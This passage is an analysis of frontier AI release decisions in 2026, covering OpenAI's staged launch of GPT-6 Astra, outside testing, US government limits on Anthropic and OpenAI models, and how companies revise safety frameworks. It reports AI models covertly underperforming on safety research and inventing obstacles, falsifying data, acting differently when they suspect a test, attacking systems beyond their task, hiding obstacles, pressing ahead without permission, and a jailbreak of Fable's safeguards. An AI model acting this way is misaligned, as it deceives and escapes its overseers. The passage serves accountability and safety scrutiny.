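OpenAI also considered what harm Astra might cause without a malicious user. In simulated office work, Astra caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 3.4% of runs, compared with 18.8% for Sol. OpenAI then replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and found 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. In a test with extremely hard hacking tasks, Sol attacked systems outside its assignment in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did.

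All these results compare Astra with a less capable model. The framework's test is how much risk of severe harm remains, which depends on both how often a model fails and what it could do when it fails. Astra could fail half as often as Sol and still be more dangerous, because it can break into systems that Sol can't. OpenAI may have addressed this in its internal report, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine how much risk remains.

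### Who outside the company tested Astra

The framework leaves outside testing largely to OpenAI's discretion, but the company kept its August promise to involve outsiders. The main results, all from the system card, were:

| Tester | Subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four unnamed private firms | Jailbreaks | Found none that met OpenAI's criteria for severity |
| UK AI Security Institute | Behaviour during simulated hacking tests | Astra took malicious actions beyond its task in 60 of 499 runs, but in only 2 of 500 when its instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet |
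| Apollo Research, which tests models for deception | Deception and sabotage | Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one research task; Sol did so in 36 of 100 |
| SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Biological safeguards | Astra refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse; Sol refused 66.2% |

None of them appears to have repeated the test behind the 91.5% figure. The four private firms did the most relevant work, because they attacked the model together with its safeguards and could see which layer blocked them. Their failure to find a serious jailbreak is better evidence than the refusal rate, though OpenAI set the criteria.

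The UK institute's result is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's claims. OpenAI recorded no attacks outside the assigned task in its own test, but the institute recorded them in 12% of runs in a different simulation. Clearer instructions removed nearly all of them, though not every user will write clear instructions. Astra often considered that the setting might be fake, and the institute doesn't know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

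Apollo had three days to test Astra, with fast access for only two. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment either way. The UK institute also reported limited time for some of its work. OpenAI had suspected a Critical rating for four weeks, and could probably have given at least some testers more time by delaying the launch.

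### Whether the stages left time to learn

OpenAI started work on safeguards before it formally decided that the model had crossed a threshold, as its framework requires, so the preparation took longer than the two days between the rating and the launch. Outsiders, however, had only those two days to respond to the claim that a Critical model was safe to release, and the system card, which contained most of the evidence, came out on launch day.

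The one-day gap between giving access to the first organisations and to the first Plus subscribers is harder to defend as a safety measure. A day is long enough to notice an outage or a filter that blocks too much, but too short to learn much about misuse, since Astra had needed 41 hours to produce a working attack on the official browser release. The first organisations were also customers in a vetted programme, so their use was unlikely to reveal what hostile users would try. In its launch statements, OpenAI didn't say what result would have made it stop the rollout.

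OpenAI probably learned more before the launch. It required Astra to pass alignment tests before staff could use it, and restricted their use at first. The company says this experience shaped the safeguards for the public version. It doesn't say how long the restricted period lasted, so outsiders can't judge whether internal use made up for the short public stages.

OpenAI released the most dangerous abilities more slowly than the model itself. Access for advanced security work began with a small group of testers, with Daybreak Blue to follow. The more permissive GPT-6 Cyber reached its first customers on November 5, nine weeks after Astra's launch. Releasing the general product within days and the hacking abilities over months is reasonable only if ordinary users can't unlock those abilities. OpenAI therefore needed strong evidence about jailbreaks before September 4, because the staged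 rollout left little time to gather more.

### What came to light after the release

On September 9 OpenAI revised the system card's discussion of alignment. It added that finding no failures in a test doesn't prove a model is reliable elsewhere, and that readers should weigh the results against Astra's remaining failures and its awareness of being tested. The correction was useful, but it came five days after Plus subscribers began using the model.

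A more serious finding followed on November 4, two months after launch, when OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that Astra did worse work on some safety research without telling anyone. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks and changed only the stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the work was framed as capabilities research and about 10% when framed as safety research. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

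The drop was associated with ethical doubts that Astra expressed about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks, so the main problem was concealment. The gap had grown during reinforcement learning, but the company didn't find the exact cause.

Pre-launch testing had missed most of this. The UK institute had looked for sabotage of safety research and found none, while Apollo's 17 falsified runs were at most a faint hint. The tests were different, so the institute did not necessarily make a mistake, but this suggests that some faults appear only when people use a model for real work over weeks. A longer period of internal use could have helped, but a slightly longer preview for outside organisations might not have, since few of them do this kind of research.

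OpenAI's framework covers such discoveries. If the company finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it must check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. It doesn't have to restrict the model in the meantime. Publishing the investigation partly met this clause, and OpenAI deserves credit for reporting a fault that outsiders would have struggled to find.

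### GPT-6.1, GPT-6.2 and the November review process

OpenAI stopped one of Astra's successors, GPT-6.1 Astra, over deceptive behaviour, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Engadget. The framework has no specific threshold for deception. But one way to argue that a model won't cause severe harm on its own is to show "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming, and deceiving people weakens that argument.

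This is the clearest sign that OpenAI will give up a release over a model's behaviour, although the public knows little about it. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results only for major deployments, so it has no duty to explain what was wrong with a model it cancels. A short report on GPT-6.1 Astra would have shown other developers what to look for and customers what behaviour OpenAI won't accept.

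That line matters because the next version had some related faults. In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reports that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated office work. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Failing to mention a missing file may be far less serious than whatever GPT-6.1 Astra did, but nobody outside OpenAI can compare the two without details of that model's behaviour.

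OpenAI's safety reviews before internal and external deployment, described in *Managing frontier AI risk*, date from November 18, after all these decisions about GPT-6 Astra. Astra went through a rougher version of the process, in which OpenAI added controls and internal tests during development. Reviewing a model earlier is an improvement when the model can cause damage before anyone outside the company uses it.

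The new process would not necessarily have slowed Astra's public rollout. Selected organisations and Plus subscribers both count as external users, so the move from one group to the other on September 4 falls within a single stage. To learn from its first outside customers, a company would need another review at that point, after those customers had had enough time to find problems.

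## Release limits requested or ordered by the US government

OpenAI chose how quickly to widen access to Astra, but it had much less freedom with its previous flagship, GPT-5.6. In June 2026, the US government asked it to withhold that model from most customers. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a government order, three days after releasing them. Neither company's safety framework provides for a stage in which officials help decide who may use a model.

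Anthropic had already worked with US agencies on pre-release tests for nearly two years, and in May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Testing only showed officials what a model could do, but in June they also began to influence when companies released models and to whom.

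### The executive order of June 2

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. Concern about Claude Mythos Preview prompted the order, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. A draft would have let the government examine models for up to 90 days before release. Companies wanted 14 days, and the final order allows up to 30.

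The order gave several departments and agencies 60 days, until August 1, to develop a classified test of hacking ability and design a voluntary framework with AI developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether an unfinished model was covered, give the government access to a covered model, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would use it early.

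Under the order, the government's 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", and so before any limited preview. News reports often describe them instead as a period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long the partners' stage may last, so the total delay before public release can exceed 30 days.

Participation is voluntary, and officials can't use this part of the order to create a licensing requirement. But the order doesn't ban licensing altogether. It leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

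### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it was disabling both models for all customers to make sure it complied. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its other models stayed available.

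Export controls usually stop goods or technology from leaving the country, but US rules can also treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the US as an export. A restriction on nationality amounted to a recall when applied to a chatbot with users around the world. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials supplied only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The concern turned out to come from a report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

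Anthropic argued that this gave attackers nothing new. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, attackers could do everything in the Amazon report with models the directive left on the market.

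This defence warrants some caution. Most of the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had the most to lose. On June 12 it described a method that found minor, already known vulnerabilities, but it didn't mention the exploit code until June 30. Its comparison also covers only what the Amazon researchers obtained. Officials may have worried about what a more hostile user could get with the same method, although Anthropic maintains that the method was narrow.

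The jailbreak also doesn't explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners already used without the cybersecurity safeguards. Officials may have cared more about foreign access to the model underlying both. But on June 22 OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, a restricted model with similar hacking abilities, and met much less political resistance. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) cited this contrast in questioning what had triggered the action against Anthropic.

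On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the export controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1, after 19 days. At that point, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on when its remaining US and foreign Glasswing partners would regain access to Mythos 5.

Anthropic made a technical change and a set of promises. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, at the price of flagging more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. It also promised the government:

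- expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint testing and research
- help in developing a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. Anthropic's list includes both new proposals and work it was already doing, so it's unclear how much the government demanded. None of the commitments has an end date, so they could outlast the dispute by years.

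### The GPT-5.6 preview

The White House offices for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, which the company had been showing to officials for about a month. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

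On June 26 OpenAI opened a preview of the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, to about 20 companies. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had expected a staggered release but not a requirement that the government approve each customer. OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government".

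OpenAI's Preparedness Framework would not have required this stage. The company said Sol, the most capable version, did not reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete exploit on its own. Below the Critical level, the framework allows general release once safeguards are sufficient, and OpenAI called Sol's safeguards its most robust to date.

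However, in the same post OpenAI also justified "a phased release" on the grounds that tests can't capture every way people might use a model and that Sol was a large step up in ability. OpenAI therefore presented the preview partly as a precaution while objecting to the government's role in it. It might have held a preview anyway, but probably a larger one.

OpenAI kept its promise of general availability "in the coming weeks" by releasing GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The promise was OpenAI's, though, and the government's support for it depended on further tests finding no problems. OpenAI had also expected to admit more companies within a week, but when the preview ended, The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* still described access as limited to about 20 partners. The model therefore seems to have gone almost directly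 from that small group to the public.

During those 13 days, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials but didn't describe them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Without those details, outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model safer.

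Officials and the company's side disagree about whether the government gave permission. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a source saying that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official's statement accurately describes the executive order, but it is hard to reconcile with a launch in which officials had vetted each customer.

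### An order and a request compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding export control directive | Request, which OpenAI accepted |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| End date | None | None from the government; OpenAI expected "the coming weeks" |
| Route of appeal | No special procedure announced | No formal decision to appeal against |
| What ended it | A new safeguard, promises to the government and the lifting of controls | More government testing and undisclosed changes |
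| Duration | 19 days without Fable 5 | 13 days of limited preview |

Anthropic chose to comply with the directive and negotiate. It would have had little chance of a quick win in court. The main export control statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of agency actions. If the directive rested on that act, the company's main arguments would have been that the directive was unconstitutional or that the department had exceeded its powers.

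OpenAI could legally have refused the request, but it came less than two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models off the market, and OpenAI needed officials' goodwill for later releases. Both companies got their models onto the market by satisfying officials in private talks. The difference in legal force still matters for the next company that disagrees, because it can refuse a request and publish its reasons, while defying an export control can bring heavy penalties.

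No EU or UK rule seems to have changed the date of either release.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on September 10. Companies that attended the briefing in early August were not allowed to scan or photograph the document, so they were essentially working from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

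The public therefore knows about the framework only through leaks. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During a government review of up to 30 days, developers would keep the model in a high-security environment and log who used it. Employees would have limited access. If that includes the developer's own staff, the framework also restricts internal deployment, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies treat fairly loosely.

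Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes the tests more relevant to what the public will get, but the company's staff may have used a model for months by the time officials first see it, which could be too late to prevent an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face. Sources told Axios that the framework has no process for publicly reporting such incidents before release.

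The framework excludes open-weight models and reportedly states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. This exclusion is realistic, because a review can't undo an open release and Chinese developers have little reason to volunteer their models for review. The exclusion also limits what a long review can achieve, since a month of government testing followed by a long partner stage could use up much of closed models' lead over open ones.

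Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Companies can attend briefings without submitting a model, however, and no public record seems to show which models, if any, have completed a review under the framework. OpenAI's August promise of government testing for Astra would be consistent with the framework but does not prove that the framework applied.

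After a meeting on September 29, companies signed a later, separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal controls, outside audits and review by a board committee. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism and that Trump called it "morally binding". CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026. The published summaries mention no limits on when a company may release a model.

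### The dispute over government control

The government has published little of its reasoning for these limits. The executive order refers to new national security considerations and protecting critical infrastructure. A fuller argument would be that AI companies profit from an early release while others bear most of the damage if a model helps attackers, and that officials know about threats that companies don't. If officials believed anyone could unlock the strongest hacking model available, they couldn't wait for Congress to write a procedure.

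Both interventions also led to changes. Anthropic blocked the reported jailbreak, and OpenAI altered its model or launch in ways it hasn't disclosed. These changes are weak evidence that the interventions reduced harm. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If the old safeguards were that strong, it is harder to see why the government had to withdraw the model before asking Anthropic to fix the flaw.

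Anthropic's main security objection is that defenders do the same work that the directive treated as dangerous. Defenders ask models to read code and fix its flaws every day, and the new classifier made Fable worse at such tasks. OpenAI also complained that its restricted preview kept good tools from cyber defenders. The two limits did hinder defenders, but probably only modestly, since both lasted less than three weeks and defenders could still use older models.

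Unpredictability could do more damage, because without published criteria a company can't know which flaws would lead to a recall. Anthropic warned, perhaps with some exaggeration, that recalling models over every narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because no developer can prevent all such jailbreaks.

People with different politics criticised the framework's secrecy. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called it "baffling" in Fortune (2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, told Semafor that the administration was creating a "de facto licensing regime". Firms that officials did not brief may also stay out of the process because they know too little about it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers had largely missed the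 framework's preview.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use their influence over the choice of partners against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the directive, but the government could more easily dispel the suspicion if it published its reasons.

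### What the companies propose instead

Anthropic and OpenAI both want the government to have a more formal role in releases than the executive order gives it. On the day Trump signed the order, OpenAI published a paper calling for a binding national framework with mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models, independent audits and whistleblower protection, according to The Decoder. Later that month, OpenAI presented the GPT-5.6 preview as a short-term step towards a "repeatable process" for releases.

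Anthropic goes further and thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, also wants the government to have that power. Such rules would limit these companies' freedom somewhat but give them more predictability, and large developers can afford the testing more easily than small ones.

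Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Its proposal has four criteria: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how little effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon method would score low on the first two, while the public evidence is too thin to score it confidently on the others. Companies and officials could use the scale to discuss such disputes in the same terms, but Anthropic hasn't proposed a score at which the government should act.

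Congress could write more of the rules for these limits into law. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier models in public view, according to Nolan (2026). To prevent a temporary limit from becoming indefinite, a law would also need a deadline for the government's decision. For example, it could let a developer release its model after 30 days unless officials had objected in writing. The developer could challenge that objection in a court with access to classified evidence.

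## Commitments that end on a date, with a new law or by amendment

The companies' clearest sunset clause is in the promises they made to President Biden's White House in 2023. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies intended these to remain in effect "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". California and the European Union have since regulated frontier AI, but it's unclear whether the promises have ended, because nobody is responsible for deciding.

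### The 2023 White House commitments

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were among the first companies to make the eight commitments. They promised to test models with simulated attacks, share information about risks, protect unreleased weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images. They also promised to publish reports on new models, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer. In the archived text, the commitments about particular models apply only to models more powerful overall than the company's current best, so a cheaper, less powerful model is exempt from them.

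The companies didn't specify whose regulations would count or how closely the rules had to match. SB 53 overlaps with several of the eight commitments. It makes large developers publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights, but has no rules on marking AI-generated content or studying bias. It is also a state law, while the companies made their promises to the federal government. The EU's AI Act matches the commitments more closely, since it requires adversarial testing of the most capable models and the marking of AI-generated material. But it's a foreign law, and it doesn't require companies to reward outsiders for finding flaws.

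The commitments probably still apply, because a promise to the US government most naturally refers to national rules. OpenAI evidently didn't think such rules were in place in September 2026, when its chief global affairs officer wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) that the company would keep supporting state legislation "until Congress acts". A company could choose a different reading if it suited it. If state laws count, SB 53 ended the commitments in January 2026. On a strict reading, they might never end, because no legislature is likely to order companies to help with "society's greatest challenges".

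The change of administration in January 2025 didn't meet the clause's condition either. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, but the companies had made their commitments before Biden issued it. However, the White House no longer had much interest in holding companies to those commitments.

None of the main companies seems to have said publicly whether SB 53 or the AI Act ended its 2023 commitments. OpenAI (2025) came closest on February 7, 2025, when it wrote that it "remains committed" to the promises it had made at the AI summits in Bletchley and Seoul, but it didn't mention the White House in that sentence. The omission matters less because companies had repeated all eight White House commitments in Seoul in May 2024, in much the same words but without the clause about regulation. SB 53 therefore didn't end the Seoul versions, even if it ended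 the 2023 promises.

OpenAI also doesn't treat the new laws as a replacement for its own rules. It presented its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) as one way of meeting the July 2023 commitments. In May 2026, with SB 53 already in force, it wrote that the framework's current version includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements".

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, takes the opposite approach to regulation. The signers expect that it may make sense to turn the accord's steps into law, but they commit to them "regardless of whether this is required of companies", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A new law therefore wouldn't end these promises, but they are narrower than those of 2023. None of the four measures listed in Infosecurity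 Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* covers public reports on new models or the marking of AI-generated content.

The accord may at least get an overseer, which the 2023 commitments never had. Trump said he would name one and that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

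### Deadlines and dated goals

At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, promised to publish a safety framework by the next AI summit, which France hosted in Paris in February 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets no consequence for missing this deadline. OpenAI had published its framework five months before it made the promise. xAI had only a draft by the Paris summit and published its finished framework in August 2025.

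The Seoul commitments let companies change their "approaches" after publication, provided they explain the changes in public. The word covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model if its risks can't be kept below the company's thresholds. Only three broad outcomes are fixed: companies must manage risks effectively, be accountable and be appropriately transparent. A company could drop nearly any specific rule from its framework and still argue that it was pursuing those outcomes.

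Missing the other dates has few consequences either:

| Promise | Date | If the company misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul signers: publish a safety framework | Paris summit, February 2025 | No stated consequence |
| Anthropic: publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | No stated consequence for the models in use |
| Anthropic: commission an outside review of whether it followed its procedures | About once a year | No stated consequence |
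| Anthropic: meet the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Depends on the goal | Anthropic discusses the failure in a Risk Report |

The annual review could reveal a late Risk Report, but the reviewer checks only whether Anthropic followed its main procedures and can't impose a penalty. SB 53 also requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, but a framework doesn't lapse if the company leaves it unchanged.

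The Frontier Safety Roadmap is Anthropic's public list of planned safety work in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. The company introduced it in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and promises to grade its own progress openly. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it failed to meet them. It keeps old versions online, so outsiders can compare them.

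Anthropic (2026) reported that it had met two goals by April 2, five weeks after version 3.0 took effect. It had launched its "moonshot" security research projects and finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Both goals measure activity, so meeting them is little evidence of whether the models became safer. However, Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

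A more demanding goal concerns keeping Claude's behaviour in line with its constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to behave. Anthropic said it was highly confident of meeting most of this goal but only moderately confident about the part that involves interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. It warned that interpretability work on a new frontier model might not be finished before the model's first release. Because the goal doesn't require Anthropic to delay a release, the company could then release the model, miss the goal and explain why later.

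The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic calls these "public goals" rather than commitments, and that even the policy's actual commitments hardly bind the company. He also finds some good details in the Roadmap, along with aspirational goals on long timelines. The criticism is fair if the question is what would stop Anthropic from releasing a model. But a public goal can still help get work done, because staff and journalists can ask about it when the date passes.

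### Who can amend a framework

Anthropic has the clearest amendment procedure. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trust cannot veto the change, but it can influence the board through the members it appoints. Anthropic must list the differences in a changelog and publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice.

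Anthropic has used this freedom more often as its models have improved. It published the first version in September 2023 and the second 13 months later. In 2026 it published five versions between February 24 and July 8. One was a comprehensive rewrite that removed its commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. An April change strengthened the policy by giving the trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. The July revision narrowed the guarantee of access to an unredacted report from all employees with regular clearance to at least 200, but it also required Anthropic to disclose when it had removed something from the public version.

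At OpenAI, changes to the Preparedness Framework seem to go through the same approval process as release decisions, apparently with no advance notice period. Google, Meta and xAI don't appear to have published comparable rules on who must approve an amendment.

SB 53 gives companies 30 days after making a material change to publish it, so the public can learn of a change after it has taken effect. Anthropic and OpenAI also use separate documents to meet their legal duties. OpenAI promises to update its Frontier Governance Framework as regulatory requirements change, and Anthropic handles such requirements outside its Responsible Scaling Policy. The 30-day rule clearly applies to these separate documents, but it may not cover every change to the companies' older voluntary policies.

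Promises that executives make outside a framework have no amendment procedure. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements giving four organisations access to what each assessment needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi, reports that OpenAI described this as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Zvi welcomes the agreements but thinks they fall short of what Altman promised. Because the pledge had no official text, OpenAI didn't have to publish a revision that would have made the difference obvious.

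One of these agreements has a fixed term. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months, and their access then ends unless the two sides extend it.

### Three revisions under pressure

#### Anthropic's evaluation deadline

The first version of Anthropic's policy required the company to evaluate its models every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days late and said the delay had improved their quality. It revised the policy that month to extend the interval to six months, explaining that it wanted to avoid rushed work. In the changelog, it added that the shorter interval had favoured frequent tests over thorough ones.

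The three-day delay was trivial, about 3% of the interval between evaluations, and Anthropic deserves credit for reporting it. But its response was disproportionate. It halved the minimum number of scheduled evaluations, from four a year to two, when it could have allowed an extra week or two for unfinished tests. The policy still required new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with improvements in how efficiently developers use it). This limited the loss, since a much larger model would be tested ahead of schedule.

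Anthropic found three other shortfalls in the same review. It had changed one set of test tasks without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and failed to design the tests in one area to show a required safety margin. It responded to the missing techniques by tracking such gaps, and to the other two shortfalls by clarifying or relaxing the policy's text. Anthropic concluded that it needed more flexible policies and better tracking of compliance. Both conclusions are reasonable, but a company that reviews its own compliance always has an incentive to favor more flexible policies.

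#### Anthropic's security standard

On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a capable foreign government. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic called this a minor revision to a footnote. It first activated the ASL-3 protections on May 22, when it released Claude Opus 4.

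Anthropic reasoned that the main danger at this level was large numbers of people getting help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft, and that few employees could steal a model. On the danger of automated AI research, it worried more about a model sabotaging the company from within than about stolen weights.

The argument about jailbreaks is incomplete because Anthropic can block a jailbreak once it finds it, but can't recall weights that a thief has published. A single insider could therefore make an unguarded model permanently available to everyone. That might be unlikely enough for Anthropic to accept, but the company could have decided this months earlier, when it wasn't about to apply the standard. Anthropic didn't say in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier wording.

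On March 31, just before ASL-3 came into use, Anthropic also dropped a commitment to define tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It reasoned that dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in neat levels. Instead, it promised to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That may be a better way to organise the work, but it removed a task that would otherwise have been due within weeks.

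#### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced on August 18, 2026 that it would rewrite its Preparedness Framework, eleven days after it concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level. It wrote that it needed a broader approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", but set no date for the new text. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that most of the framework dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems OpenAI is building.

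More than three and a half months later, the new text still doesn't seem to have appeared, and OpenAI released Astra under the old one. OpenAI therefore didn't raise the Critical threshold or weaken the safeguards to let Astra through, which was the obvious fear. The changes it announced in August, such as stronger isolation of its research systems, made its practices stricter.

OpenAI announced these changes in company posts, as it did its safety reviews in November. It can change a practice described in a post without issuing a new version of any document, so outsiders have to piece together its current rules from several announcements and guess which ones it regards as commitments.

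OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a tightening, with "stronger requirements" for what it means to reduce risks sufficiently. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agreed that the new structure was more sensible, though it complained that the safeguards were vague. The revision also added a clause allowing OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Readers will need to compare the next version with this one, because OpenAI's summary may not mention what the company has removed.

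### Whether late revisions empty the promise

Companies wrote their first frameworks before they had seen the models they were meant to control, so some of the rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy, for example, called for stronger protections once a model showed certain abilities to copy itself and survive without human help. By 2024 Anthropic no longer thought those abilities justified the full protections, and changed the policy so that they led to further testing instead. Keeping the old rule would have meant spending effort on the wrong problem.

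Fixed rules can also be too weak. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company hadn't monitored the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model's abilities. OpenAI needed to be able to add monitoring quickly. OpenAI can also go further than its framework requires. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems explained that the model had become less honest about its actions and more inclined to press ahead without permission, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

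A commitment is only valuable if the company keeps it when doing so is difficult. It is easy to promise to meet a strict standard before the deadline arrives. If the company can relax the standard in the week it takes effect, outsiders learn little from the promise about how the company will behave. The people revising the standard also know exactly which model the change will affect and what a delay would cost. They may believe every reason they give and still notice reasons to relax a rule much more quickly than reasons to keep it.

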